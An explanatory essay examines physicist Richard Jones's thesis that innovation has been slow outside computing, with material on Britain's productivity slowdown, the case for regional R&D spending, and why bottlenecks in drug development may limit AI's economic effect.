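# Richard Jones on slow innovation in the physical world and what it implies for AI forecasts

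## Jones's claim that innovation has slowed outside computing

Richard Jones is a British physicist who writes about innovation and economic growth. He trained as an experimental polymer physicist and became a Fellow of the Royal Society in 2006. He then moved into research policy, first as a pro-vice-chancellor at the University of Sheffield and later as a vice-president of the University of Manchester, where he retired in September 2025. He has written the blog Soft Machines for more than twenty years. His short e-book *Against Transhumanism* argues against the "technological singularity", the idea that accelerating technology will soon bring a sharp break in human history.

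Jones holds that innovation has been fast in computing but slow in much of the rest of the economy, above all in energy, materials and medicine, and that this helps explain why rich countries now grow so slowly. The claim matters for forecasts about artificial intelligence because forecasters who treat computing as typical of all technology will expect the whole economy to advance as quickly. Jones has sketched three scenarios for AI's economic impact and does not forecast stagnation. He writes on Soft Machines that nobody knows how things will turn out, "least of all me".

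Labour productivity is economic output per hour worked. Growth in total factor productivity is the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. To estimate it, economists subtract the growth of hours worked and of capital, each weighted by its share of national income, from the growth of output. If output grows by 3 per cent and the weighted inputs by 2 per cent, total factor productivity has grown by 1 per cent. Economists often read this remainder as technological progress, though it also includes anything else they have failed to measure.

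Research and development (R&D) is organised, funded work to create new knowledge and products. Its link to productivity is loose. Jones (2023) points out in *Productivity, Innovation and R&D* that an invention does little for a whole economy until many firms have adopted it, and often adapted it in use.

### Many technologies, many speeds

Jones made the argument most directly in *Responsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation*, a Soft Machines post from about late 2014 that grew out of a lecture at University College London. He starts with the puzzle that productivity growth has slowed even though gadgets go out of date ever faster, a trend that leads many people to conclude that technology is accelerating. The economist Robert Gordon's figures for the United States show total factor productivity growing fastest in the 1960s, and at only a fifth of that rate by the time Jones was writing.

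Jones argues that different technologies advance at different speeds. Some improve quickly, others slowly, and a few regress as experienced people retire and take their knowledge with them. He sorts innovation into three realms, in rising order of difficulty: the digital (software and data), the material (physical products and energy) and the biological (living systems). On this view, the economy is slow because progress in the two harder realms is slow.

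Simple arithmetic makes the last step plausible. If a tenth of an economy raises its productivity by 10 per cent a year and the rest does not improve, the whole economy improves by 1 per cent. This does not prove the step, though. Jones allows that many factors contribute to the slowdown, and he does not estimate how much of it comes from the harder realms.

Jones's example of digital innovation is Twitter. By one account, the entire early service ran on a co-founder's IBM laptop with a wireless card. A handful of engineers with a good idea could build a global business because the expensive part, decades of public and private research on chips, networks and software, was already done. *The UK's Innovation Deficit & How to Repair it* (Jones, 2013), a fuller paper, stresses that the fast-moving digital realm depends on one product of the material realm, the microprocessor.

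Material innovation needs money and people for years before anything works at scale. Jones's main example is the Haber-Bosch process, which turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia for fertilisers and explosives. Fritz Haber worked out the chemistry, and Carl Bosch turned it into an industrial process at the German company BASF. Jones cites the energy historian Vaclav Smil's estimate that this second step cost about $100 million at 1919 prices. Jones puts this at roughly $1 billion in today's money, or $19 billion as an equivalent share of the economy. The German state paid about half because it wanted explosives. The lasting result was fertiliser, and Jones's figures for the share of the world's people who would have no food without it range from a third to more than half. Scaling up a process like this means solving one engineering problem after another, in plants where a mistake can kill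 people.

Biology adds two difficulties. Nobody fully understands the systems involved, so research relies more on trial and error and less on design than researchers like to admit. Living things also respond to interventions, as when bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics. Jones's evidence is the cost of developing a new drug, which has doubled about every nine years since 1950, after inflation. By 2010, a new drug cost an average of $2.17 billion in R&D, including spending on failures. The analyst Jack Scannell named this pattern Eroom's law, which is "Moore" spelled backwards. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years.

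Theranos, the blood-testing company that collapsed in scandal, shows what can happen when investors bring expectations from digital technology into biology. In *Bad Innovation*, a 2018 post on Soft Machines, Jones describes how the company promised many tests from a finger-prick of blood. It ended up diluting the tiny samples so that a modified commercial machine could handle them, which often left too little of the target molecule to detect. A software company can fake a product until it works and only annoy a few users, but Theranos gave patients unreliable results.

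### Energy and medicine

Jones's clearest evidence that research effort shrank comes from energy. Britain privatised its electricity industry in 1990. The combined R&D spending of the privatised electricity, gas and water utilities fell from £170 million in 1994 to £15 million by 2005. Jones argues that the new owners found it more profitable to extract cash from the assets than to invest in them. Government spending on non-nuclear energy research and demonstration also fell, from £104 million in 1983 to £16 million in 2001. Liberalisation does not account for the whole decline in energy R&D, because much of it came from winding down the nuclear programme, which took 68 per cent of the public budget in 1981.

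An independent study supports the basic account but complicates the lesson to be drawn from it. In *Why and How to Subsidise Energy R+D*, Jamasb and Pollitt (2015) describe a collapse in British electricity innovation after the reforms, followed by a recovery, and link the collapse to an initial lack of support policies. If that is right, a liberalised market is compatible with healthy research as long as someone funds the research.

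Nuclear power shows how long the damage can last. In 2014 the British government planned 18 gigawatts of new nuclear stations. By late 2025 none of it was operating, and only 3.2 gigawatts was under construction, at Hinkley Point C in Somerset. In *Ownership, Control, National capability*, Jones reports that the estimated cost of that station rose from £18 billion in 2016 to between £31 billion and £34 billion in 2024, in constant 2015 prices. He partly agrees with the many commentators who blame regulation. Protecting fish from the cooling-water intake, for example, cost £700 million. But the items he can trace to regulators run to hundreds of millions of pounds, and the overrun is more than ten times that.

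He puts more weight on the loss of "national capability", by which he means people who know how to do the work, organisations that let them do it, and networks that connect those organisations. Britain finished its previous nuclear station in 1995. France, with a much stronger industry, had similar trouble at Flamanville, where construction costs rose from €4.3 billion to €13.2 billion. The French state auditor blamed skills lost during a gap of about fifteen years between projects.

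Others give regulation a larger role. The policy researcher Sam Dumitriu told the UK Parliament that a new British nuclear plant costs about six times as much per kilowatt as one in South Korea. Policy Exchange's *Realising the Fingleton Review* calls regulatory reform essential but, like Jones, says it will not be enough alone. The physical task is no harder in Britain than in South Korea, so most of the cost difference must come from institutions and practice, whether or not regulation is the main cause. A ranking of realms by difficulty therefore does not explain the difference.

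Medicine had a different problem, because its funding continued. Jones and Wilsdon (2018), in *The Biomedical Bubble*, describe a British research system that put a growing share of its funds into biomedical science while the drug industry got less and less for its R&D spending. The Medical Research Council's share of research-council spending rose from 16 per cent in 2004 to 24 per cent in 2015. The return on R&D at the world's biggest drug companies was 3.2 per cent by one estimate, below their cost of capital. Jones and Wilsdon mainly mean a social bubble, in which enthusiasts reinforce each other's commitment beyond what a cost-benefit analysis would support. They want medical research to continue, but with more of it devoted to areas such as prevention, which received 5 per cent of health research funding.

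They are less sure of the causes than the slogan suggests. The inputs to drug research, above all genome sequencing, became far cheaper, so rising input prices cannot be the cause. The whole approach, from basic cell biology to a drug target to a medicine, may be flawed, or the remaining problems may be harder. A new drug must beat every old one, including effective drugs that now cost almost nothing. Researchers may already have dealt with most of the diseases they can reproduce well in animals, and some diseases may not be treatable with drugs. In phase III trials, the last and most expensive stage, 84 per cent of failures were due to lack of efficacy.

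Eroom's law is a crude measure because it counts approved drugs without accounting for how much good each one does. Jones and Wilsdon also note that the trend levelled off slightly after 2012, which they tentatively attribute to incentives for developing drugs for rare diseases.

### Why markets make small improvements

Jones blames the slowdown in large part on a turn towards competitive markets and finance-led companies since about 1980, rather than seeing it as a fact of nature. He argues against the economist Friedrich Hayek's view that useful knowledge is scattered among millions of people, that no planner can gather it, and that the market is the best (perhaps the only) way to use it. On this view, entrepreneurs should be free to try things, and customers will pick out what they need.

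Jones accepts much of this but objects that the search is local. If every possible technology is a point in a hilly landscape, where height stands for usefulness, a competitive market is good at climbing the hill it is already on, since each small step up pays for itself. Reaching a higher hill may mean going down for years first, and investors who want quick returns will not fund that. Jones calls the big moves "saltations", a biologist's word for sudden jumps, and says that free markets cannot deliver them.

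Hundreds of thousands of people can write a phone app, and customers quickly sort the good from the bad. A new airliner, by contrast, takes years and tens of billions of dollars before the first sale, and two companies, both with state support, share nearly the whole market. Jones finds the same pattern in earlier breakthroughs. A regulated telephone monopoly funded Bell Labs, where the transistor was invented. Twentieth-century chemical firms operated in something close to a cartel. Military budgets paid for much of early computing, and for the internet and satellite navigation. He argues that in Britain, ICI and GEC funded large industrial laboratories from the profits of established businesses until takeover pressure, deal-making and restructuring broke the companies up.

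The history shows that protected money often accompanied large innovations, but not that they required it. The decades Jones admires also differed from ours in many other ways, including that two superpowers were preparing for war. He mentions expensive state failures such as Concorde, and replies that people forget the state's part in the successes. That is fair, but it leaves the success rate unknown. Pharmaceuticals are a more serious problem for his argument. Drug companies have patents, which are temporary monopolies, and they draw on enormous public spending on basic biology. They had much of what Jones says markets fail to provide, yet their productivity fell.

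### Other accounts of stagnation

Several better-known writers share Jones's view that innovation has slowed outside computing. Gordon supplies the productivity data and argues that recent inventions matter less than those of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, such as electricity and the internal combustion engine. The investor Peter Thiel summed up the complaint as "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters". People who agree that innovation has slowed can still disagree about what to do, since Thiel is a libertarian and Jones wants the state to finance large projects.

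Jones disagrees with the economist Tyler Cowen about why innovation slowed. Cowen says America has already picked the "low-hanging fruit" of innovation. Jones calls this a bad metaphor, because the great twentieth-century technologies came from huge and sustained investment. He wrote in 2013 that innovation slowed because societies chose to spend less on it.

The best-known evidence against that explanation is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They found that the number of researchers had risen while progress per researcher had fallen. Keeping up the pace of Moore's law, for example, took about eighteen times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. If they are right, a country that restores its old research budget should not expect its old rate of progress to return.

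Jones's account seems to fit British energy research, where spending collapsed, while Bloom's seems to fit drugs. By 2018 Jones had moved some way toward Bloom's view. He and Wilsdon still find the fruit metaphor imprecise, but they treat the problems behind it as real possibilities.

### Hard cases

Cheap solar power is the hardest case to reconcile with Jones's three realms. The cost of solar-energy systems has fallen by more than 99 per cent since the 1970s, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Wide range of innovations contributed to costs of photovoltaic systems*. Digital advances and better paperwork don't account for most of this fall. MIT's *Improve solar and other clean energy tech look beyond hardware* reports that "soft technology", the processes for designing and deploying a system, contributed far less than earlier estimates suggested. Battery prices have also dropped, from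 around $790 per kilowatt-hour in 2013 to $115 in 2024, according to WORLD.MINDS. Both are physical products in the sector where Jones saw a crisis. In 2014 he thought low-carbon energy on the necessary scale was unlikely in the near future.

Solar partly fits Jones's argument. It took about half a century, and public research and economies of scale both helped, which matches his picture of material innovation as slow and expensive. It fits his account of markets less well. The Santa Fe summary describes close to 100 key innovations, many of them from other industries, so a long series of small steps seems to have produced a transformative result. Jones could answer that someone had to support the industry while its product was still too expensive. That may be true, but it is a different claim from saying that large changes need large jumps.

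Jones's classification of the microchip raises the same problem. He puts it in the material realm, and for decades it improved faster than almost anything else people made, although that pace has since slowed. The material realm therefore includes some of the fastest-improving technologies on record as well as nuclear power. One likely reason for the difference is how often people get to practise. Factories make chips, solar cells and batteries in vast numbers, so engineers can use each batch to improve the next, whereas Britain goes decades between building reactors. Jones's remark about nuclear skills, that "learning happens by doing", probably predicts the speed of improvement better than his three realms do.

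The mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 do little to undermine Jones's thesis, because their rapid development relied on decades of earlier work. Companies produced a vaccine within a year of the discovery of the virus, about a tenth of the usual time, as Foley notes in *The first Covid-19 vaccines have changed biotech forever*. IFP, in a history of the technology, calls this the culmination of decades of exploration. The vaccines also needed a way to get fragile mRNA into cells, and Jones describes the fatty nanoparticles that do this in *Nanomedicine comes of age with mRNA vaccines*. The vaccines are evidence, though, that biological development need not always take ten years once the groundwork exists and governments are in a hurry.

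The distinction between the realms might also disappear if digital tools speed up work in the other two. Jones expected these tools to help, but denied that fast progress in one realm could fully make up for slow progress in another. The drug industry's record up to the late 2010s supports him, since new drugs kept getting more expensive even as computing and sequencing became cheaper and more abundant. That record predates today's AI systems for drug discovery, so it doesn't show what effect they will have.

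Some versions of Jones's thesis are easier to refute than others. The claim "many technologies, many speeds" is true and almost impossible to refute, because it fits both fast and slow cases. It is still enough to block the inference that everything will improve quickly because chips did. The ranking of realms is a stronger claim, and solar cells, batteries and chips are good evidence against it as a general rule. His account of causes is harder to test. Jones can blame lost research funding where progress stopped, as in British energy, and the difficulty of biology where progress slowed despite funding, as in medicine. Both explanations may well be correct, but to test them he would have to say in advance which one applies to a given technology, and the three realms are too coarse for that.

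## Britain's productivity slowdown and the case for regional research spending

Jones has worked out his argument in most detail for Britain, where growth slowed sharply in the 2000s after a long decline in industrial research. To date the slowdown, he fits a simple curve to the official figures for labour productivity. The curve grows at one constant rate until a certain date and at another constant rate afterwards. It may bend at that date but not jump:

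P(t) = P₀ · e^(g₁(t − T)) before the break, and P₀ · e^(g₂(t − T)) after it.

Here P is output per hour, T is the date of the break, P₀ is productivity at that date, and g₁ and g₂ are the two growth rates. A computer adjusts T, P₀, g₁ and g₂ to minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the data. In *Ten years of banging on about productivity*, a Soft Machines post, Jones reports that the best fit puts the break in 2005.

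Output per person fell behind too. In *The UK's continuing economic growth crisis*, on Soft Machines, Jones shows that it grew by 2.3 per cent a year from 1955 to 2008 and returned to that trend after every recession, but has not done so since. By late 2025 it was 29 per cent, or £16,500 a person, below the old trend. In a 2023 Soft Machines post, *The UK's crisis of economic growth*, he put the gap at 25 per cent. Some of the increase may be due to the steeper trend line, as the earlier calculation used growth of only 2.1 per cent a year.

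From 2010, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's official forecaster, repeatedly predicted that productivity growth would return towards its old rate. It accepted only in 2017 that this might not happen soon.

### The 2026 revision

In 2026 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) changed the way it measures hours worked. It had relied on a survey that increasingly overstated them and so understated growth in output per hour. *Introducing our improved measure of productivity* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the new method, which combines several sources, raises estimated productivity growth between 2009 and 2019 from 0.7 to 1.3 per cent a year. Taylor, who heads productivity statistics at the ONS, still describes the slowdown after 2008 as significant.

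Recent growth also looks healthier. Output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.5 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to the ONS's *Labour productivity, UK* (2026), and 8.8 per cent above its 2019 level, according to McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles's *Q3 2026* (2026). Part of the latest rise came from a 0.5 per cent fall in hours, and The Productivity Institute's *The boom in the denominator* (2026) warns against assuming that firms have become better at what they do. The Resolution Foundation's *Forget the hype and gloom* finds that the recovery is spread throughout the economy and does not attribute it to an AI boom.

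The revision does not affect Jones's figure for lost output per person, because it changes the estimate of hours and not of output, but it does change the explanation for the loss. Resolution Foundation's *Revision of labour* (2026) calculates that average weekly hours fell by about 5 per cent between 2007 and 2024, whereas the old figures showed a 1 per cent rise. Shorter hours therefore explain some of the missing income, and poor productivity explains less of it than Jones supposed. On the new figures, Britain moves from second worst to second best in the G7 for productivity growth between 2007 and 2019. Its level of productivity remains well below that of France and Germany, which suggests that much of the gap is older than the financial crisis.

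The OBR cut its long-run assumption for productivity growth before the autumn 2025 Budget and may now be too pessimistic. The Resolution Foundation points out that the new assumption looks lower than Britain's average since the financial crisis.

### Why the date of the break matters

Jones argues that Brexit cannot have started the slowdown, which began before the 2016 referendum, though he thinks Brexit made it worse. If productivity growth broke from its trend in 2005, the financial crisis cannot have been the original cause either. Jones increasingly suspects that the crisis itself resulted from Britain's weakening ability to grow. That would be a reason to look for causes in decisions of the 1980s and 1990s, including the cuts in industrial and energy research.

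The curve is not enough evidence on its own. It doesn't allow for a sudden drop, so a crash can look like a slowdown that began earlier. Suppose productivity grew by 2.5 per cent a year until 2008, fell by 4 per cent at once, and then grew by 0.5 per cent a year. The later trend line, extended backwards, would meet the earlier one two years before the crash, so the best fit would put the break at around 2006 even though nothing changed until 2008. Jones also used figures that the ONS has since revised back to 1997, so the curve needs refitting.

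Other evidence does support an early date. *The UK Productivity Slowdown* (Martin, 2025) reviews the research and argues that underlying growth began to weaken before 2008, but an unusually good year in finance kept the 2007 total up. Piton and Cadamagnani (2026) at the Bank of England, in *Is UK productivity growth low?*, cite evidence that the slowdown began as early as the mid-2000s.

They also find the slowdown in every G7 country. Between 1998–2007 and 2008–2019, annual productivity growth in the market sector fell from 2.5 to 0.3 per cent in Britain, from 2.9 to 1.5 per cent in the United States, and from 2.4 to 0.7 per cent in France. Fernald and Inklaar describe very similar slowdowns in the United States and northern Europe in *The UK Productivity "Puzzle" in an International Comparative Perspective*. British privatisations and takeovers cannot explain why France slowed down. They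 might explain why Britain slowed down more, but Piton and Cadamagnani expected the new measure of hours to add about 0.4 percentage points to British growth, which would remove much of the difference.

### Which industries slowed

Jones wants economists to look at particular industries, because a national average can hide several unrelated problems. In *The UK's top six productivity underperformers*, on Soft Machines, he discusses a 2018 analysis by Rebecca Riley and colleagues. It found that computer programming, energy, finance, mining (mostly North Sea oil), pharmaceuticals and telecoms made up a fifth of the economy but accounted for three-fifths of the fall in productivity growth. More recently, he has listed the main contributors as transport equipment, pharmaceuticals, software and telecoms. The economists Diane Coyle and Jen-Chung Mei similarly traced most of the slowdown to manufacturing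 and to information and communication, according to socialscience.international's *UK Growth, Productivity, and Investment*.

Pharmaceuticals fit Jones's wider argument best. Labour productivity in the British industry grew by 9.7 per cent a year from 1999 to 2007, then shrank by 11 per cent a year from 2008 to 2015. Jones attributes the fall to Eroom's law, the decades-long decline in the productivity of drug research, which affects production and sales after a delay. But the industry boomed until 2007 despite that decline, so something else must help to explain the sudden reversal. The industry was also small, and at its best it contributed 0.11 percentage points of the economy's 2.8 per cent annual productivity growth.

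The slowdown in software complicates any simple contrast between fast digital and slow physical innovation. If digital technology advances quickly, software firms should be among the last to slow down. Jones admits he is on "less sure ground" here, and wonders whether work moved to India or programming became a cheap commodity. He suggests that the slowdown in telecoms may reflect slower improvement in processors, Chinese competition, and the difficulty of measuring better quality.

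A partial answer is that an industry whose productivity was growing exceptionally fast can contribute heavily to a slowdown and still have faster productivity growth than most others. Piton and Cadamagnani find this in manufacturing. They also report that IT services have recently contributed more to British productivity growth than any other industry. Even so, fast technical progress in computing did not stop productivity growth from slowing at the British firms closest to it.

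### Oil, finance and business research

Jones's broader explanation for Britain's weakness is "Dutch disease", which can occur when a country exports a lot of oil or gas. The earnings push up its currency, other exporters lose customers, and workers and capital move into the booming industry. Jones thinks North Sea oil did this to Britain and the financial bubble of the 2000s added to the damage. In 2015 he looked at early estimates of total factor productivity by sector. Productivity peaked in 2003 in the sector that included oil and in 2007 in finance, while it grew steadily in manufacturing and information technology. He concluded that oil and finance had squeezed out sectors with better long-term prospects and then failed.

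Britain's industrial history is consistent with this. In the 1970s, manufacturing made up a larger share of the economy in Britain than in any other G7 country, but by the financial crisis Britain's share was the smallest. Dutch disease can help explain this decline, but not why productivity growth within pharmaceuticals or software then collapsed. Jones now calls Dutch disease a helpful but partial explanation.

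He also blames low business R&D, which he attributes to short-termism among shareholders and managers. The link to productivity is plausible, but its size is uncertain. Piton and Cadamagnani note that researchers find the slowdown in manufacturing and technology puzzling because those industries kept investing heavily in R&D. They also find that Britain's low rate of business investment comes close to the G7 average once manufacturing is excluded. Low investment therefore partly results from Britain's small manufacturing sector, and the same may be true of low R&D spending.

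### A Resurgence of the Regions

Jones proposed a programme based on this diagnosis in a May 2019 working paper, *A Resurgence of the Regions*, which he introduced on Soft Machines. He argued that British R&D was too small for the economy, too weak in industrial and translational research, and too concentrated in places that were already rich. Translational research turns scientific results into usable products and processes. British policy had focused on academic science and skilled graduates, in the hope that companies would do the rest. Jones objected that the industrial laboratories university scientists might have collaborated with no longer existed.

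The first of these faults now looks less serious, because in 2022 the ONS found that its surveys had missed much of the research done by smaller firms and revised the national total sharply upwards. The geographical argument depends less on that total. Jones compared public and business R&D in each region and sorted the regions into four groups, which he also set out in NCUB's *Innovation, regional economic growth and the UK's productivity problem*.

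| Public R&D | Business R&D | Regions | What Jones recommended in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | South East, East of England | Treat them as examples of a successful knowledge economy |
| High | Low | London, Scotland | Raise business R&D |
| Low | High | West Midlands, East Midlands, North West, South West | Use public money to support and expand what firms already do |
| Low | Low | North East, Yorkshire and the Humber, Wales, Northern Ireland | Invest more, carefully aimed at building business R&D |

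Both measures are necessary because the ratio of public to private R&D spending does not by itself show whether the government is neglecting a region. In London the government spent 78 pence on R&D for every £1 of private money, against 20 pence in the West Midlands. Figures for 2017 from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder, imply a ratio of about 84 pence in the North East. Public funding there was modest, but the ratio was high because the region's companies did so little research.

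Jones proposed new translational research centres outside the South East. His model is the Advanced Manufacturing Research Centre (AMRC) in Sheffield, which the University of Sheffield built around partnerships with Boeing and Rolls-Royce. Company engineers work there alongside university researchers, and the centre trains apprentices. Boeing and McLaren later opened factories nearby. Jones expects such factories to help the local economy both by being highly productive themselves and by passing on skills and higher standards to local suppliers.

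The AMRC is good evidence that a research centre can attract advanced manufacturers to a declining industrial area, but weaker evidence that such centres can transform a region. Yorkshire and the Humber had only 4 per cent of British business R&D in 2017, and in 2024 Jones still counted it among the regions with weak private innovation. One centre may be too small to change this, and Jones makes the same complaint about most British regional policy.

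Jones also wanted the government to create demand for new technology. Defence once provided this demand, and he thought clean energy and health could do so instead, because the state is the main customer for new treatments and guarantees the prices paid to new power stations. It could therefore insist on cheaper low-carbon power, or on equipment that makes social care better and more affordable, and place some of the research in poorer regions. These aims can conflict, because the cheapest solar panel may come from abroad, and a government that insists on local suppliers may pay more for its electricity.

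### The missing £4 billion

A year later, in *The Missing £4 billion*, which Jones summarised on Soft Machines, he and the data scientist Tom Forth calculated what it would cost to raise public R&D spending per person everywhere else in the UK to the level in London, the South East and the East of England. The North of England would need another £1.6 billion a year, the Midlands £1.4 billion, South West England £580 million, Wales £420 million and Northern Ireland £250 million, a total of £4.25 billion. Scotland would need almost nothing.

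The headline figure is therefore the cost of equal spending per head. It does not measure how much regions would gain economically, and Forth and Jones call it a crude calculation. Some news reports used a much larger number. For example, Research Professional News' *Nesta calls for funding change so regions are not missing out* put the regions' shortfall at £12 billion a year. That matches £4 billion of public money plus £8 billion from business, the two-to-one ratio that Forth and Jones found typical of other countries. They offered the ratio as a rule of thumb, and it does not prove that £1 of public money will attract £2 of private money, least of all in regions where firms do little research.

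Their evidence on concentration is stronger. The areas containing London, Oxford and Cambridge had 21 per cent of the population and 31 per cent of business R&D, but 46 per cent of public and charitable R&D. Between 2007 and 2014, London and its two neighbouring regions received 71 per cent of a series of major investments in research buildings and equipment. Each new facility then needs money to run for years, which draws further spending to the same regions.

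Forth and Jones built an online tool that lets users give different weights to research excellence, business R&D, manufacturing and help for poorer places, but they did not want a formula to allocate the money. They also wanted the government to devolve a quarter of its planned increase in R&D funding, as O'Brien explains in *Innovation Deals*. They thought regional imbalance in research explained at most part of Britain's economic divide.

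### From Downing Street to Manchester

These ideas reached the government quickly. Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, recommended the 2019 paper on his blog around the time of that year's general election, according to UnHerd's *How would Dominic Cummings revive the regions?* (2019). In early 2020 the science minister, Chris Skidmore, used Jones's chart and repeated his phrase about a resurgence of the regions in a speech at Durham, *Levelling up research and innovation right across the United Kingdom*. But Skidmore accepted only part of the programme. He promised poorer regions more of a growing budget but ruled out taking money from the strong ones. Jones wanted new centres, whereas Skidmore said that institutions "cannot be designed from scratch" and that he would rely on existing ones.

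In 2022 the government set a target to increase public R&D outside the Greater South East by 40 per cent by 2030, and gave £100 million to three city regions, including Greater Manchester. By then Jones had moved to Manchester and become scientific adviser to Innovation Greater Manchester, a partnership of local government, business and universities. The partnership aimed to create 100,000 jobs, according to Times Higher Education's *Innovation theorist challenged to walk the talk on 'levelling up'*.

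British R&D shows no sign of shifting away from the Greater South East (London, the South East and the East of England), which had 52 per cent of it in 2017. In an October 2024 note for the Foundation for Science and Technology, Jones put its share at 55 per cent, compared with 36 per cent of the population. The ONS changed its methods between the two dates, so the rise may not be real.

The productivity figures are more hopeful. Productivity has grown fastest in the North West since 2019 and slowest in London, although London's output per hour is still 28.2 per cent above the national average, as Financial News reports in *London output per hour stays 28.2% above UK average but stalls* (2026). Taylor advises caution with these regional figures, because the ONS has not yet applied its new method to them. They also don't show that research spending caused the difference in growth, since a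 modest programme that began in the early 2020s could hardly have raised a whole region's productivity so soon.

### Should the money go where research is strong?

Many scientists and ministers defend the present pattern because they think research money achieves more where research is already excellent. If discoveries made in Cambridge benefit the whole country, it hardly matters where the laboratory is. The Tony Blair Institute replies that such benefits fade quickly with distance. Jones and Forth add that research strength partly results from past funding, and that the present system fails even in its own aim of rewarding excellence. Jones also argues that poorer regions have the most room to catch up, so helping them is the most realistic way to raise national growth.

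None of this shows how much an extra pound of public research spending would achieve in Manchester compared with Cambridge. High business R&D in the North West suggests that companies there find research worthwhile, but it does not show what more public research would add.

Critics also doubt that the weakest regions could use the money, because these regions may lack absorptive capacity, the ability of a firm or region to take up and use technology developed elsewhere. *Capacity-building barriers to S3 implementation* (2019), a study of Crete and Central Macedonia, found that local firms could not exploit university research and that much of the research was too abstract for them. The Tony Blair Institute wants Britain to strengthen local capacity before providing the money.

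Jones largely accepts the problem, and it is one reason he divides the regions into groups. In his 2024 note he suggests that regions with strong business R&D may already have the capacity to use more public money, and says that the North East, Wales and Yorkshire need careful, systematic help first. Jones (2020) similarly said that local government would have to build up its own expertise before it could manage devolved research funds. He still disagrees about the order, since a region can hardly build capacity without money, and a translational centre is meant to create capacity by training people and showing firms how to use new methods.

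In 2019 Jones listed machine learning among the technologies that British companies were failing to exploit. Britain is now only just behind the United States in adopting AI, according to Piton and Cadamagnani, but a national average can hide large regional differences. A small manufacturer in Sunderland can buy access to the same models as a bank in London, but it is less likely to have engineers who can connect them to its machines, managers with time to reorganise the work, or a nearby research centre that has already tried it. Jones's regional work leaves open how places without these resources can acquire them, and whether centres like the AMRC could reach enough firms to make a difference.

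## Why bottlenecks in laboratories and factories could limit AI's economic effect

A small manufacturer that can buy access to an AI model may still lack the people to use it, and Jones thinks whole economies face a similar problem. In *Productivity and artificial intelligence*, a Soft Machines post from late 2023, he asks why a decade of rapid progress in AI had had no detectable effect on productivity growth. He calls this the new Solow paradox, after the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

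Jones describes two ways to resolve it. The pessimistic one is that AI, like other recent inventions in Gordon's view, will matter less than the great inventions of the past. The optimistic one is that the gains will come late, because firms must first change how they work.

Optimists usually cite electricity as a precedent. Early factories had one steam engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts. In Lubroth's interview *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell, the analyst who named Eroom's law, says that American factories first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor, kept the shafts and belts, and gained little. The large gains came, he says, over the following twenty or thirty years, as owners rebuilt their factories to bring power to each workstation. Jones adds that productivity may fall during such a change before it rises.

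Jones does not choose between the two resolutions. He argues more narrowly that AI raises productivity only to the extent that the tasks it speeds up are rate-limiting steps, the slowest stages that set the pace of a whole process. Large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, should therefore help most where reading and writing hold up the work. Jones mentions computer code, marketing, routine legal services and management consultancy. He expects other kinds of machine learning, which find patterns in large datasets, to do more for new medicines and clean energy.

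The electrical precedent also suggests a weakness in this argument. Once factories had electricity, their layout held them back, but their owners could change it. Bottlenecks depend on how work is organised, so today's may not be the ones that limit a reorganised industry.

### Why faster searches have not produced cheaper drugs

Jones applies the argument to medicines, beginning with AlphaFold, a program from the AI company DeepMind that predicts the shape of a protein. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional structure, which largely determines what the protein does. Researchers had tried for decades to predict this structure from the sequence of amino acids. AlphaFold does so with great accuracy, using correlations between known sequences and structures.

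Jones gives two reasons for its success. The problem was well posed, with a definite input and answer, and academic laboratories had spent decades building a public, carefully checked collection of protein structures. The physician and drug-industry writer David Shaywitz adds a third in *AI in Drug R&D* (Shaywitz, 2026). Evolution has conserved the way proteins fold, so data from even very distantly related species are useful.

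Drug development rarely offers such conditions. BenevolentAI, a British company that used AI to look for drugs, announced in 2021 that it would list on the Amsterdam stock exchange at a value of €1.5 billion. In 2023 it laid off 180 people after one of its drug candidates failed in a Phase II trial, the first serious test of whether a drug benefits patients. By the end of that year its shares were worth €90 million. Jones says he has no reason to think the company was badly run. One failure is weak evidence in any case, since about two-thirds of all drugs that enter Phase II go no further.

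Scannell's explanation of why so many drugs fail is the better evidence. He points out that about 90 per cent of projects fail in people, although nearly all presumably worked in the mice and cell cultures that researchers tried first. The industry has plenty of molecules to test but lacks disease models (animals, cells or other stand-ins for a patient) that reliably predict what a molecule will do in people. Scannell says that training AI on data from poor models "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second".

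AI's effect on drug development depends heavily on which step it improves, as an invented example shows. Suppose a drug programme takes ten years, two of them spent searching for a molecule. If AI makes the search ten times faster, the programme still takes 8.2 years. Even an instant search would leave eight. Now suppose testing each candidate in people costs $100 million and one in ten succeeds, so a company spends $1 billion for every approved drug. Doubling the success rate cuts that to roughly $500 million. The real saving would be somewhat smaller, because a candidate that survives longer costs more to test.

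Scannell makes a stronger claim about disease models. He broadly accepts that raising the correlation between a model's results and the results in patients by 0.1 can be worth as much as screening a hundred times more molecules. This sounds implausible, but a simple calculation shows why it can be true. Suppose the true quality of molecules follows a bell curve, and a company picks the one that scores best in its disease model. The expected quality of the winner is

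expected quality = ρ × m(N),

where ρ is the correlation between the model and the patient, N is the number of molecules, and m(N) is the expected top score among them, in standard deviations. The top score rises very slowly with N. It is about 3.85 for ten thousand molecules and 4.86 for a million. A company with a correlation of 0.4 and a million molecules can therefore expect a winner of quality 1.94. With a correlation of 0.5 and only ten thousand molecules, it can expect 1.93.

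*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a review led by Andreas Bender, reaches a similar conclusion. Shaywitz, one of its co-authors, reports that the team modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success rate at different stages, and that raising the success rate around Phase II helped most. Much AI work focuses on far earlier stages, where data are plentiful. Scannell is also a co-author, so the review is not an independent check on his view. But Daphne Koller, who runs the AI drug company insitro and so has reason to be optimistic, largely agrees. She writes that the industry is getting good at making drug molecules, but often for the wrong biological targets. By her count, about a quarter of the drug-target pairs in development in 2024 involved 37 targets.

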